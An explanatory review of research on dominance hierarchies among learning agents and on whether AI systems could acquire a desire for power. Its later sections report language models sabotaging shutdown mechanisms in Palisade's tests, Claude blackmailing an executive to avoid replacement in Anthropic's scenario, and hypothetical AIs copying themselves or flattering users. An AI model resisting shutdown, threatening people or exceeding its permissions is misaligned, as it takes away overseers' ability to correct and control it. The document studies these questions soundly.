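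If one agent always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, they get 5 and −2 points, an average of 1.5 per agent. The dominant agent would lose 5 points by switching to dove, and the subordinate would lose 8 by switching to hawk. Neither gains by switching alone, even though the subordinate is worse off than when both chose at random. Taking turns as hawk would give each agent 1.5 points on average, but the agents had no record of earlier rounds and so couldn't tell whose turn it was.

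Learning tends to push a pair towards a fixed order. If one agent happens to play hawk half the time, its opponent scores 1.5 points more with dove than with hawk. The opponent learns to play dove more often, so the first agent scores more by playing hawk. A small accidental difference can grow until one agent nearly always plays hawk and the other nearly always plays dove.

### Six agents that know only whom they face

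Rachum and colleagues separately trained 300 populations of six agents each. They paired the agents at random for every round, and each agent could observe only its opponent's ID number. Each agent had its own neural network, which a standard learning algorithm adjusted after every 512 rounds. Agents received only the points from the table, with no extra reward for winning or rank.

One agent counted as dominant over another if it played hawk at least 55 percentage points more often when the two met. For example, an agent that played hawk 90% of the time against an opponent that played it 10% of the time would qualify, with a gap of 80 points.

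The agents formed stable hierarchies. In most of them, the top agent played hawk against all five others, the next against four, and so on down to an agent that yielded to everyone. If all six keep to these roles, the top agent averages 5 points a round and the others average, in order of rank, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2. Only the bottom agent does worse than it would if all six chose at random.

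The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Most appeared only once, and the most common appeared three times. All the agents learned in the same way and were equally strong fighters, so chance determined which ranked highest.

Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained cycles, in which, for example, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss settled each of the 15 pairs among six agents, about 98% of hierarchies would contain cycles, because only 720 of the 32,768 equally likely outcomes put all six agents in a single line. The result in one pair must therefore have affected the others.

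A likely reason is that each agent used the same network against every opponent. When it learned that playing hawk worked against one, it probably became a little more aggressive towards the rest. *Game theory in biology*, a review, describes a similar effect in animals. An animal that has won a fight often becomes more likely to beat a stranger, and one that has lost becomes more likely to lose again, though not in every species.

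Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with animals. Hens in 14 groups of four tended to keep their positions, as the agents did. In 20 groups of 12 male mice and 30 populations of 12 agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be in a cycle. The match with the mice is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the learning speed that made the agents most similar to the mice.

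### Hidden identities and newcomers

A hierarchy of this kind requires agents to treat opponents differently. The second-ranked agent, for example, has to yield to one opponent and play hawk against the other four. To test whether the hierarchy depended on recognition, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the number identifying an agent's opponent with a random one. They tried 11 levels of accuracy, from always correct to completely random, with ten populations at each. The less accurate the numbers were, the less the two members of a pair differed in how often they played hawk. Since the researchers changed only the accuracy of the numbers, this is good evidence that recognition helps cause the hierarchy.

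In another experiment, the researchers moved some trained agents into new populations and filled the remaining places with untrained ones. They trained the newcomers and checked whether they ended up in the same order as the agents they had replaced. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median agreement was 80%, counting only the six pairs of newcomers. A random order would have given 50% agreement on average.

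The newcomers could learn their places from how the experienced agents treated them. Suppose the original order ran from A at the top to F at the bottom, and only B and D remain. The newcomer in A's place finds that both yield, so it learns to play hawk. The newcomer in F's place loses 10 points when it challenges either of them and only 2 when it gives way, so it learns to play dove. When these two newcomers meet, each probably leans towards its predecessor's role. But B and D treat the newcomers in E's and F's places alike, so chance decides which of those two ranks higher.

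Rachum and colleagues call the experienced agents enforcers, because their steady aggression punishes any subordinate that rebels. The agents play hawk because it has usually been rewarded against that opponent, so they can punish rebels without intending to. The researchers suggest that the newcomers could teach a third population, so a hierarchy could outlast all the agents that first formed it. Human institutions can persist in the same way, when new employees learn whom to obey from people who learned it themselves.

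### Rank without ambition

The experiment shows that a rank order can form among agents that don't want rank. People who wanted only food and safety could presumably form one too, if they often competed for the same things and could recognise each other.

The result depends on payoffs that Rachum and colleagues chose. If two hawks lost only 1 point each, hawk would be the better choice whatever the opponent did, and both agents would keep fighting. If a hawk gained nothing from a dove, agents would have no reason to play hawk. In Chicken Coop, the researchers' version for several agents, the agents also cannot share the prize, leave the group or join forces against a bully, all of which limit dominance among people. Whether AI systems would form hierarchies in practice therefore depends partly on whether the people who deploy them make them compete for the same things.

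The agents didn't seek power in the sense that worries AI researchers, either. An agent got its points at the end of each round and then met another random opponent, so it never had to consider whether losing points in a fight now would make a rival more submissive later. Chicken Coop didn't require the reasoning that leads Stuart Russell's coffee robot to disable a person. An agent learned, for example, that playing hawk scored well against opponent 3, and its high rank was a side effect of learning this about several opponents.

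Rachum and colleagues point out that some newer learning algorithms account for how an agent's behaviour changes what its opponents learn. An agent trained with one of these might behave aggressively so that others would learn to give way. That would be much closer to seeking dominance as a means, but the researchers left testing this for future work. They used a single learning algorithm, and in early trials with faster learning the agents kept changing rank.

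### What evolution adds to learning

In 2021 the zoologist Olof Leimar published a model of animal hierarchies that combines learning with evolution. The animals learn from experience when to be aggressive and when to submit, and natural selection changes their inherited traits, such as how quickly they learn, over many generations. Rachum and colleagues consider Leimar's results similar to their own, but Leimar wanted to reproduce what real animals do, whereas Rachum's team wanted the simplest conditions in which a hierarchy would appear.

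Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, extended the model. They simulated 2,000 groups of eight animals that differed in fighting ability and could judge each other's strength only roughly. Every fight did some damage, which weakened an animal and made it more likely to die. At the end of the season, the survivors' reproduction depended partly or wholly on their rank.

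Hierarchies formed quickly, and nearly every pair settled its order in its first contest. Unlike in Chicken Coop, rank largely reflected strength, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89 in most versions of the model and a somewhat lower one when only the top animal gained offspring from its rank. Learning can thus produce a hierarchy even among equals, but when animals differ in strength, the stronger ones usually rank higher.

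When Leimar and Bshary removed all the costs of fighting, no hierarchy formed, because the animals never stopped fighting. How much an animal could gain from rank also mattered. If only the top animal benefited from its rank and most offspring didn't depend on rank at all, weak animals evolved to give up after a few defeats. They could still reproduce without fighting, so they had little reason to risk injury.

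Leimar and Bshary also let the animals inherit a reward for acting aggressively, whatever the outcome. The agents in Chicken Coop had no such reward. A later model of the same kind, in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, includes it too. The models probably need this reward because rank brings offspring only at the end of the season, when the contests are over and an animal can no longer learn from the result. During a fight, the animal mostly notices the harm. If it learned only from that, it would presumably avoid fighting and end up with a low rank.

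This is another form of Robson's argument about desires for useful things, except that the inherited reward is for aggression rather than for rank itself. Chicken Coop agents did not need an inherited reward because a successful hawk got its 5 points immediately. An agent that learns by trial and error is therefore less likely to discover the benefits of dominance when they arrive late, unless something rewards dominance sooner or the agent can plan.

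Natural selection may also favour a taste for aggression because other animals are learning at the same time. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Five animals repeatedly choose between two actions, and each scores a point for every other animal that chooses the opposite one. If they all choose at random, each averages 2 points. If one of them instead always chooses the first action, the other four learn to favour the second, choosing it two thirds of the time, the rate at which both actions give them the same average score. The animal that never switches then averages 2.67 points, because the others have learned to choose the opposite action more often.

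An animal that overestimated the reward from one action could gain in the same way, since it would stick to that action for longer. Members of the same team had earlier found that, when one of two actions is more cooperative, natural selection leads animals to overvalue the reward from the less cooperative one. So a bully that enjoyed winning more than the food was worth might get more food, because its neighbours would learn sooner that it wouldn't back down. The neighbours only have to learn from what happens to them, whereas the rivals of Omohundro's retaliating agent need to know what it wants.

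McNamara and colleagues also looked for selection that drives animals towards opposite biases, so that some become habitual aggressors and others habitual yielders. They found clear selection of this kind in a game where animals search for food or take it from others. In the Hawk–Dove game it was very weak, and it weakens in larger groups, where each animal has less effect on what the rest learn.

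### Language models with job titles

The agents in Chicken Coop were not trained on any text, so they couldn't have copied their hierarchies from people. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, much of it about bosses, experts and subordinates. If they defer to each other, they may be imitating that writing.

In a master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a 1972 experiment on American airmen. The airmen worked in pairs and judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. All were enlisted men, but the experimenters told each one that he or his partner was an officer. Each man then saw his partner's answer and could change his own. The theory behind the experiment predicted that people would defer more often to a partner of higher rank, even though military rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

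In Barkett's version, two language models each rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each was shown the other's role and rating and could revise its own rating. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and others paired it with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

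| Pair | Roles | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Senior and junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior and junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior and senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

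Two identical models behaved very differently when one was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee". With equal roles, they deferred almost equally often. The thesis gives the number of trials as 50 per condition in its method description but about 500 in its results. If there were 500, a gap of 35 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

But besides mentioning rank, the prompts told the models whose judgement should carry more weight. In a pilot study whose prompts described only the partners' credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant. Barkett concludes that the models were mainly following instructions. If so, the person who wrote the prompt created the hierarchy, whereas in Chicken Coop it arose from the agents' own contests.

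Barkett also argues that differences in ability matter more than job titles, because GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred about three-quarters of the time regardless of its role. But when the roles were equal, GPT-4.1 nano deferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo just as often, so the difference in ability didn't put either model above the other. Deferral may be more common between different models simply because they disagree more often. Two copies of the same model probably give the same rating fairly often, which leaves nothing to defer about.

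Imitation of human text remains a strong rival explanation for the effect of the roles. Barkett accepts that the models' training data almost certainly included the 1972 experiment and a great deal of other research on status. He argues that the models weren't simply reproducing a famous result, because their behaviour differed from the human findings in several ways. However, a model could learn that trainees give way to team leaders without drawing on any experiment, because novels, emails and office manuals are full of examples. Barkett suggests comparing models trained with and without writing on social psychology, but researchers would have to remove far more than that to rule out imitation.

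The thesis warns that AI systems might one day compete for status, but it doesn't provide evidence that they do, since no model could change its rank or had anything to gain by doing so. The models' deference shows how they respond to the ranks they were assigned.

Groups of language models can also settle on a convention without central coordination. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which models met in pairs and tried to agree on a name for something. Groups of up to 200 models came to share one name from as many as 26 options. But agreeing on a name benefits every model equally, whereas a dominance hierarchy requires some agents to accept a worse outcome.

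A closer test would have language models play Chicken repeatedly for points, with neutral labels and no job titles. If different groups of identical models settled into different rank orders, as the populations in Chicken Coop did, training on human writing could hardly explain which model ranked highest. It might still explain why the models formed a hierarchy at all, because that writing covers Chicken, pecking orders and the advantages of backing down.

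## Could training give an AI a desire for power of its own?

An AI might acquire a desire for power during training, even though it has no ancestors to inherit one from. Training keeps behaviour that earned reward, much as natural selection keeps traits that helped animals reproduce. In a 2024 essay, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that training could produce intrinsic power-seeking, a tendency to seek power even when this serves none of the AI's other goals. His earlier theorem about shutdown concerned power only as a means.

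### How reward could create an appetite for power

Turner expects developers to want AI systems that finish tasks reliably without supervision, and training to strengthen whatever behaviour gets the tasks done. Many tasks require everyday forms of power, such as money to run a business or computers to run experiments. The AI will complete these tasks by gaining such resources, so training will repeatedly strengthen the actions that gain them. Turner concludes that the strengthened parts of the network will probably make the AI seek power for itself as well as for its user.

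That last step is the most doubtful. Turner calls the outcome likely on his website, but gives it only "a decent chance" in the summary he posted on the AI Alignment Forum as TurnTrout. His reason for expecting it is that a reward strengthens an action regardless of the motive behind it.

Suppose an AI's tendency to rent more computers is the sum of two numbers. One applies only when the computers would help with the task, and the other applies whenever computers are available. Both start at zero, and each success adds 0.1 to every number that applied. After ten successful tasks that needed extra computers, both numbers are 1. If the AI then finds computers it doesn't need, the availability number still applies, so it rents them. But if it rents useless computers in ten more tasks, and the availability number drops by 0.1 each time, that number returns to zero while the usefulness number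 stays at 1.

Real networks have billions of adjustable numbers, none of them labelled by motive, but the same difficulty arises. If power helps with every task in training, rewarding success can't favour a network that seeks power to finish the task over one that seeks power for its own sake.

Turner suspects that chatbots learned to flatter people in a similar way. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people tend to rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. Training therefore strengthens flattery along with helpfulness. This example shows that training can reward behavior developers didn't intend, but not that a means has become an end, since a chatbot may flatter people only because flattery earns approval.

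In a mild case, an AI might rent slightly more computing power than it needs or bargain so hard that it loses future business. In a serious case, it might copy itself onto other computers "just in case" and explain that this will help it serve its user. Turner thinks it could do this without any long-term plan or ill will towards people, and might sincerely believe its explanation.

### Is this only prudence?

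The pseudonymous writer gwern, commenting on the forum post, saw no difference between this and ordinary instrumental convergence. An AI that does many kinds of work for huge numbers of people can't foresee everything it will need, so it has good reason to keep some savings or spare computing power, much as people buy insurance. Even if part of the network simply seeks power, gwern thinks the motive of the whole can still be instrumental, just as a muscle simply contracts while the person moving it may be trying to pick up a cup.

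According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner replied that he meant a desire of the whole agent. An agent with this desire would seek power even when no larger plan called for it.

Turner predicted that AI systems built within three years of his essay would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar situations without any apparent larger plan. As gwern points out, a prudent AI would fit both predictions, so they can't distinguish an AI that wants power for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means.

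The removal test could show whether an AI wants power for its own sake. An experimenter might give the AI its last task on an account that closes at midnight, then offer it extra computers that cost its user money and stop working when the account closes. The AI would first have to show that it understood all this. If it wanted spare computers only as insurance, it should refuse them. If it kept paying for them, and found new ways to get them when the experimenter blocked the usual one, that would be evidence that it wanted them for their own sake. The experimenter would also need to test a second AI, trained on equally difficult tasks that never required extra resources. If only the first AI bought the useless computers, its training was probably the reason.

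The difference matters for safety because an intrinsic desire for power could persist after the AI finished its task or developers changed its goal. Even an AI with short, harmless tasks might have such a desire.

Turner wants developers to look for feedback that treats the two motives differently. Rewarding good results or good methods doesn't do this, because an AI with either motive may gain the same resources in the same way. He suggests basing the reward partly on activity inside the network, but doesn't explain in the essay how to recognise the wrong motive there.

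### The agent that collected keys

Singh and colleagues rewarded their simulated agents for something useful, such as avoiding thirst. An agent can also start pursuing a means that nobody rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest, and was rewarded for each chest it opened but not for picking up keys.

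During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

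*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game, and its mazes show why training may fail to correct a desire for keys. Suppose each key or chest takes ten steps to reach. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that wants only chests picks up 3 keys and opens 3 chests, which takes 60 steps. An agent that also wants keys does the same. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that wants only chests still needs 60 steps. The agent that also wants keys may spend 100 steps collecting all 10, leaving time to open only two chests before the game ends at step 128.

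Power could be like the keys. If an AI in training never has more money or computing power than it can use, wanting them for their own sake doesn't hurt its performance. The difference between wanting them for their own sake and wanting them as a means would appear only later, when it had plenty.

By the removal test, the agent wanted keys as an end, because it collected them even when they were useless. But it couldn't reason about what keys were for or learn from the new mazes, so it may have had only a habit of collecting them. Langosco and colleagues don't report how often it did this, and they accept that some other goal might explain their agents' behavior.

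It can also be unclear what such an agent wants. In another of their games, an agent had to reach a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. One part of the agent chose its actions, and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part that estimated reward had apparently learned to value the wall instead of the coin, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right.

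That agent usually ignored the coin when the researchers put it somewhere else. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels were far more likely to go to it. The researchers didn't try the equivalent with keys, but the coin result suggests a remedy for power-seeking. Developers could include training tasks that offer useless resources and penalise the AI for taking them.

### Tests with language models

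Language models can reason about what a resource is for, so they may not make the same mistake. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language models working as agents, tested whether a means can turn into a goal during a single run. The models' overall goal was to reduce emissions, but they first pursued profit as a means to it. The longer they pursued profit, the more they strayed from the original goal afterwards. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet strayed substantially, mostly by failing to act. Their stated goals generally matched their behavior.

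This is the closest test so far, but it doesn't show that training gave the models a new desire, because their networks don't change during a run. In another part of the experiment, some models kept to their goal by repeating the pattern of their earlier answers. Repetition could equally have kept the models pursuing profit. If so, the tendency would disappear when they started again with an empty record.

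Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. At each point, the researchers gave it the same 76 scenarios, and a second AI judged whether its responses showed reasoning associated with behaviors such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people.

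The judge found such reasoning in 19 responses after the model had learned from examples and in 29 after it had learned from comparisons. The number rose to 35 early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 9 by the end. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 36% after learning from examples to 22% at the end.

So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more inclined to talk about seeking power. But these results barely test Turner's argument. A model doesn't need money or control over anyone to solve a mathematics problem, so training on such problems has few power-seeking actions to strengthen. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that broader kinds of reinforcement learning might have a different effect.

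The measurements are also uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers cut off each response at a fixed length, so if the model learned to reason longer, the judge may have missed more of its reasoning later in training. And a response that discusses avoiding shutdown doesn't establish that the model wants to avoid it. A better test of Turner's argument would be to train a model for months on tasks that require resources, such as running a business, and offer it useless resources along the way.

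### Competition and domestication

Even if training gave only a few AI systems a desire for power, those systems might spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour them. Natural selection requires individuals that differ, later generations that resemble earlier ones, and some kinds that spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three requirements, because developers build many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed.

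Hendrycks expects power-seeking to help an AI succeed. An AI with more influence and resources can do more for its owner, so more people will adopt it. An AI told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. A company will hesitate to switch off an AI that its daily operations depend on, so that AI will probably outlast one that is easy to remove.

By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well. His argument therefore doesn't require AI systems to want power for its own sake. Competition would equally favour systems that seek power as a means, if they behave the same way.

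In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or keep them from breeding, so in many breeds gentle, obedient dogs have had more offspring. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody chooses which ones reproduce. But developers choose which AI systems to copy and release, and Boudry and Friederich expect them to reject any that seem deceitful or domineering. This wouldn't make every AI safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

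The disagreement is about which systems people will copy. Suppose half the AI agents in use obey the law strictly and half cut corners, and companies copy the corner-cutters 10% more often each generation. After ten generations, 72% of agents will cut corners. But if inspectors also withdraw a fifth of the corner-cutters each generation, the share of agents that cut corners will fall to 22% over the same period.

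Hendrycks thinks competition will weaken such controls. Developers have already replaced programs whose rules they could inspect with more capable networks they barely understand. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also improve safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators and courts punish them. They concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and is harder to understand. But breeders also knew nothing about genes and still produced gentle dogs, though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

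A crash or a bite is easier to notice than a hidden motive. Unlike a dog, which doesn't know what its breeder is looking for, an AI might work out what its trainers are looking for and hide its desire for power. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an AI that was already selfish would have reason to hide this desire, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. Turner's argument could explain that, since rewarding an AI for ordinary work might create the desire before the AI had any reason to hide it.

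Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without permission and competed for computers. They would then resemble domestic animals that had gone feral, and natural selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven source of selfish creatures in both software and biology. He finds the argument from instrumental convergence much weaker.

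In their 2026 article *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish selection by human breeders from selection in an open environment, but they are more worried about escape. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they think a language model could predict what it needs to survive and then find code that provides it, without depending on a chance mutation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want central human control over the copying of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". Boudry disputes their forecast but also supports banning the release of AI agents that can copy themselves.

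### Desires that breeders didn't intend

Domestication can create terminal motives as well as remove them. People bred retrievers to bring back shot birds, and many retrievers will happily fetch a ball all afternoon, even when nobody needs it back. Developers who reward an AI for obtaining money and computing power could give it a desire for both for their own sake, even if the AI never escapes or copies itself. Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that a market will automatically produce selfish AI systems, but Turner's argument would still apply to systems under complete human control.

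Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that language models have no interests of their own. A moth's camouflage helps its genes to spread, but nothing about a language model's future copies depends on whether it deceives anyone once in use. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on things such as a network's parameters and training methods, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Turner's argument, however, requires only selection among parameters. A motive can also outlast the benefits that produced it, as the human taste for sweetness does.

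In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, and cutting their reward to zero if they resist shutdown. That should discourage any resistance during training. But it doesn't guarantee that an AI will want only what developers reward, since the agent in the mazes pursued keys without ever being rewarded for one.

If training did produce a desire for power, it would probably differ from the human one. An AI in training doesn't have to win a mate or outlive a rival, and when it fails, developers usually adjust it and try again. The tasks it is rewarded for may constantly require money, computing power or access to other people's systems, so it could come to want these for their own sake. It would have much less reason to want admiration or high rank, unless its training rewarded those too.

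## Does power-seeking behaviour in an AI show a motive like ours?

An AI that wanted money and computing power for their own sake would collect them, but so would an AI that only needed them for a task. People call both AIs "power-seeking", though the term can describe either a motive or behaviour. An employee who calls her manager power-seeking usually means that he enjoys being in charge. Turner and colleagues were describing behaviour when they proved their theorem about shutdown. They meant only that, under most goals an agent might have, it does best to keep its options open. Arguments about AI often switch from one meaning to the other.

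### Motive and behaviour can come apart

The table gives a human and an AI example of each combination. "Motive" here means a desire for power for its own sake.

| | Seeks power | Doesn't seek power |
|---|---|---|
| Has the motive | A politician runs for office because he enjoys ruling. An AI keeps renting computers after it has finished its work. | A clerk longs to give orders but never applies for promotion because he expects a refusal. An AI with an appetite for computers leaves them alone while its developers are watching. |
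| Lacks the motive | A reformer runs for office to pass one law. A robot disables its off switch so that it can deliver coffee. | A gardener turns down the post of head gardener because she would rather plant things. A chess program plays on until someone unplugs it. |

Of the four AI examples, only the chess program is an existing system. Running for office or staying in a junior post doesn't show whether someone has the motive, since the clerk and the gardener both stay in junior posts.

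In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that AI systems don't mind being switched off, since no chess program resists when someone turns it off one move before checkmate. But a chess program can choose only between chess moves, so it couldn't resist even if staying on would help it win. Its behaviour is little evidence of what an AI that can run commands on a computer would do.

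### Two faulty inferences

The argument that AI won't seek power because it never evolved can go wrong by switching between these meanings. An AI without a desire for power isn't power-seeking in the sense of having that motive, but it might still try to take power from people, as the coffee robot shows.

Boudry comes close to this argument when he says that people who expect AI to protect itself are mistaking their own reflection for the machine's destiny. He has a better argument in his proposal to give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, because such goals would remove the instrumental reason to resist shutdown however AI came about. In an exchange with readers of the Human Progress newsletter, he also agreed that an AI could kill someone without wanting to do anything bad. He thinks taking over the world is different, because an AI would need stable aims and would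 have to plan far ahead to succeed. He would be willing to say that an AI like that cared about the result.

When a language model threatens someone to avoid replacement, which looks like power-seeking, people mistakenly conclude that it wants power or fears death as they would. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew to prevent them from disconnecting it, then says that it is afraid. Someone who reads about a real AI resisting shutdown can easily assume that it is afraid too.

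Inferring a motive from behaviour usually works with people. A man who fights off an attacker almost certainly fears death, because nearly everyone has inherited that fear. We need both his behaviour and our knowledge of human beings to conclude this, and we have no such knowledge about a language model.

The first mistake may lead people to give an AI more access than is safe, on the grounds that it has no ambition. The second may lead them to watch for human signs of ambition, such as rivalry or vanity, and overlook a system that gathers power without showing them.

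### What was the action for?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to identify an agent's reasons without assuming that it has feelings. It defines an outcome as intended if a different action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't have lit the fire if the insurer had been going to pay anyway, but he would have lit it even if the car had been certain to be destroyed without it. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

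In simplified form, an agent that chose action a over action b intended outcome O if

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(b), with O as a would have made it],

where U measures how good the result is for the agent and E is the average over everything that might happen. O must also contain nothing unnecessary, or side effects would count as intended.

Suppose delivering coffee is worth 1 to a robot, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off first. The robot can disable the switch, but this takes time and lowers the value by 0.05. Disabling the switch is therefore worth 0.95, and leaving it alone is worth 0.5, so the robot disables it. If the robot were certain to stay on either way, leaving the switch alone would be worth 1, and the robot would not disable it. This shows that it disabled the switch in order to stay on. Now suppose that disabling the switch also scratched the robot's paint. If the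 paint were certain to be scratched either way, leaving the switch alone would still be worth only 0.5, and the robot would still disable it. The scratch was therefore a side effect.

This definition counts means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues say that their coffee robot intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off, as well as to deliver the coffee. We can use the removal test to find out whether the robot also wants to stay on for its own sake, by guaranteeing that the coffee will be delivered. If another robot will deliver it anyway, leaving the switch alone is worth 1 and disabling it is worth 0.95, so our robot leaves it alone. If the robot also valued staying on at 0.2, disabling the switch would be worth 1.15 and leaving it alone would be worth 1.1, so the robot would still disable it.

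Agents often have several reasons for one action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. Guaranteeing only one of these benefits may not change what she does, so the test has to cover combinations of outcomes.

Intentions also depend on beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

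Nobody can reliably read an AI's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues suggest changing the situation and watching whether the AI changes its behaviour. They prove that this test gives the same answer as their definition if the agent always finds the best action in the new situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, at best. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the video-game agent that had learned to run to the wall, it kept running to the wall, so the coin wasn't its reason for running.

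Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to make the user say "monkey" and moved on once it had succeeded, as an agent with an instrumental goal would.

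The method can also mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence more likely made GPT-4 notice what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm, than removed its reason for translating. Yet someone applying the method mechanically would conclude that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Researchers usually change an outcome for a language model by changing the words of a prompt, and the new words may also change the model's beliefs and goals.

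### Experiments with shutdown and blackmail

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of AI systems seeking power because their goals conflicted with people's. But Ethan Perez and his co-authors had found in 2022 that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to say that they wanted power and wanted to avoid shutdown. Such answers are weak evidence of a motive, because a model can learn from novels what a machine is supposed to say.

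By 2025 Palisade Research had given leading language models a simple task and set up a mechanism to shut them down before they finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the mechanism and completed the task. How often they did this depended on the model and on how the researchers worded the instruction to allow shutdown. Some models interfered even when the researchers explicitly told them not to.

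A reader of the Human Progress newsletter put this result to Boudry, who had written that language models are indifferent to being shut down. He replied that the models had no stable drive to survive and were trying to complete the task as given, which in some settings they took to include interfering with the shutdown. But Stuart Russell's coffee robot behaves in nearly the same way. Boudry's reply counts against the models having a terminal desire to survive, which instrumental convergence doesn't require.

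Another reader argued that if a model can "care" about answering a question correctly, it cares in the same sense about a shutdown that would prevent it from answering. Boudry compared the models to a chatbot that writes love letters without being in love. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the models felt anything, but it is less reassuring about what they might do, because a sabotaged shutdown mechanism doesn't work whether or not the model that sabotaged it felt anything.

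Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested in 2025 that Palisade's models were confused, because their instructions told them both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated plainly that allowing shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. A model with a strong desire to survive would still have had reason to resist, so this is good evidence against that motive in those models. Confusion is a less complete explanation for the models that interfered after being explicitly told not to.

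Researchers could apply Ward and colleagues' test more directly by telling the models that another program will finish the task if they are shut down. If the models then allowed the shutdown, they had been interfering to protect the task. If they still interfered, even when the test was reworded, they might want to keep running for its own sake.

In the same year, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that placed models in fictional companies. In one scenario, Claude was handling a company's email when it learned that an executive planned to replace it at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. According to *Claude is HAL*, a short commentary on the study, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were more likely to make such threats the more advanced they were.

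Boudry calls this narrative continuation. The scenario's designers had planted the affair where Claude would find it, described the replacement as a kind of death, and written emails in which colleagues mourned the loss. A model trained on human stories will continue such a story in the obvious way. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says a model placed in a romance novel would produce romance just as readily.

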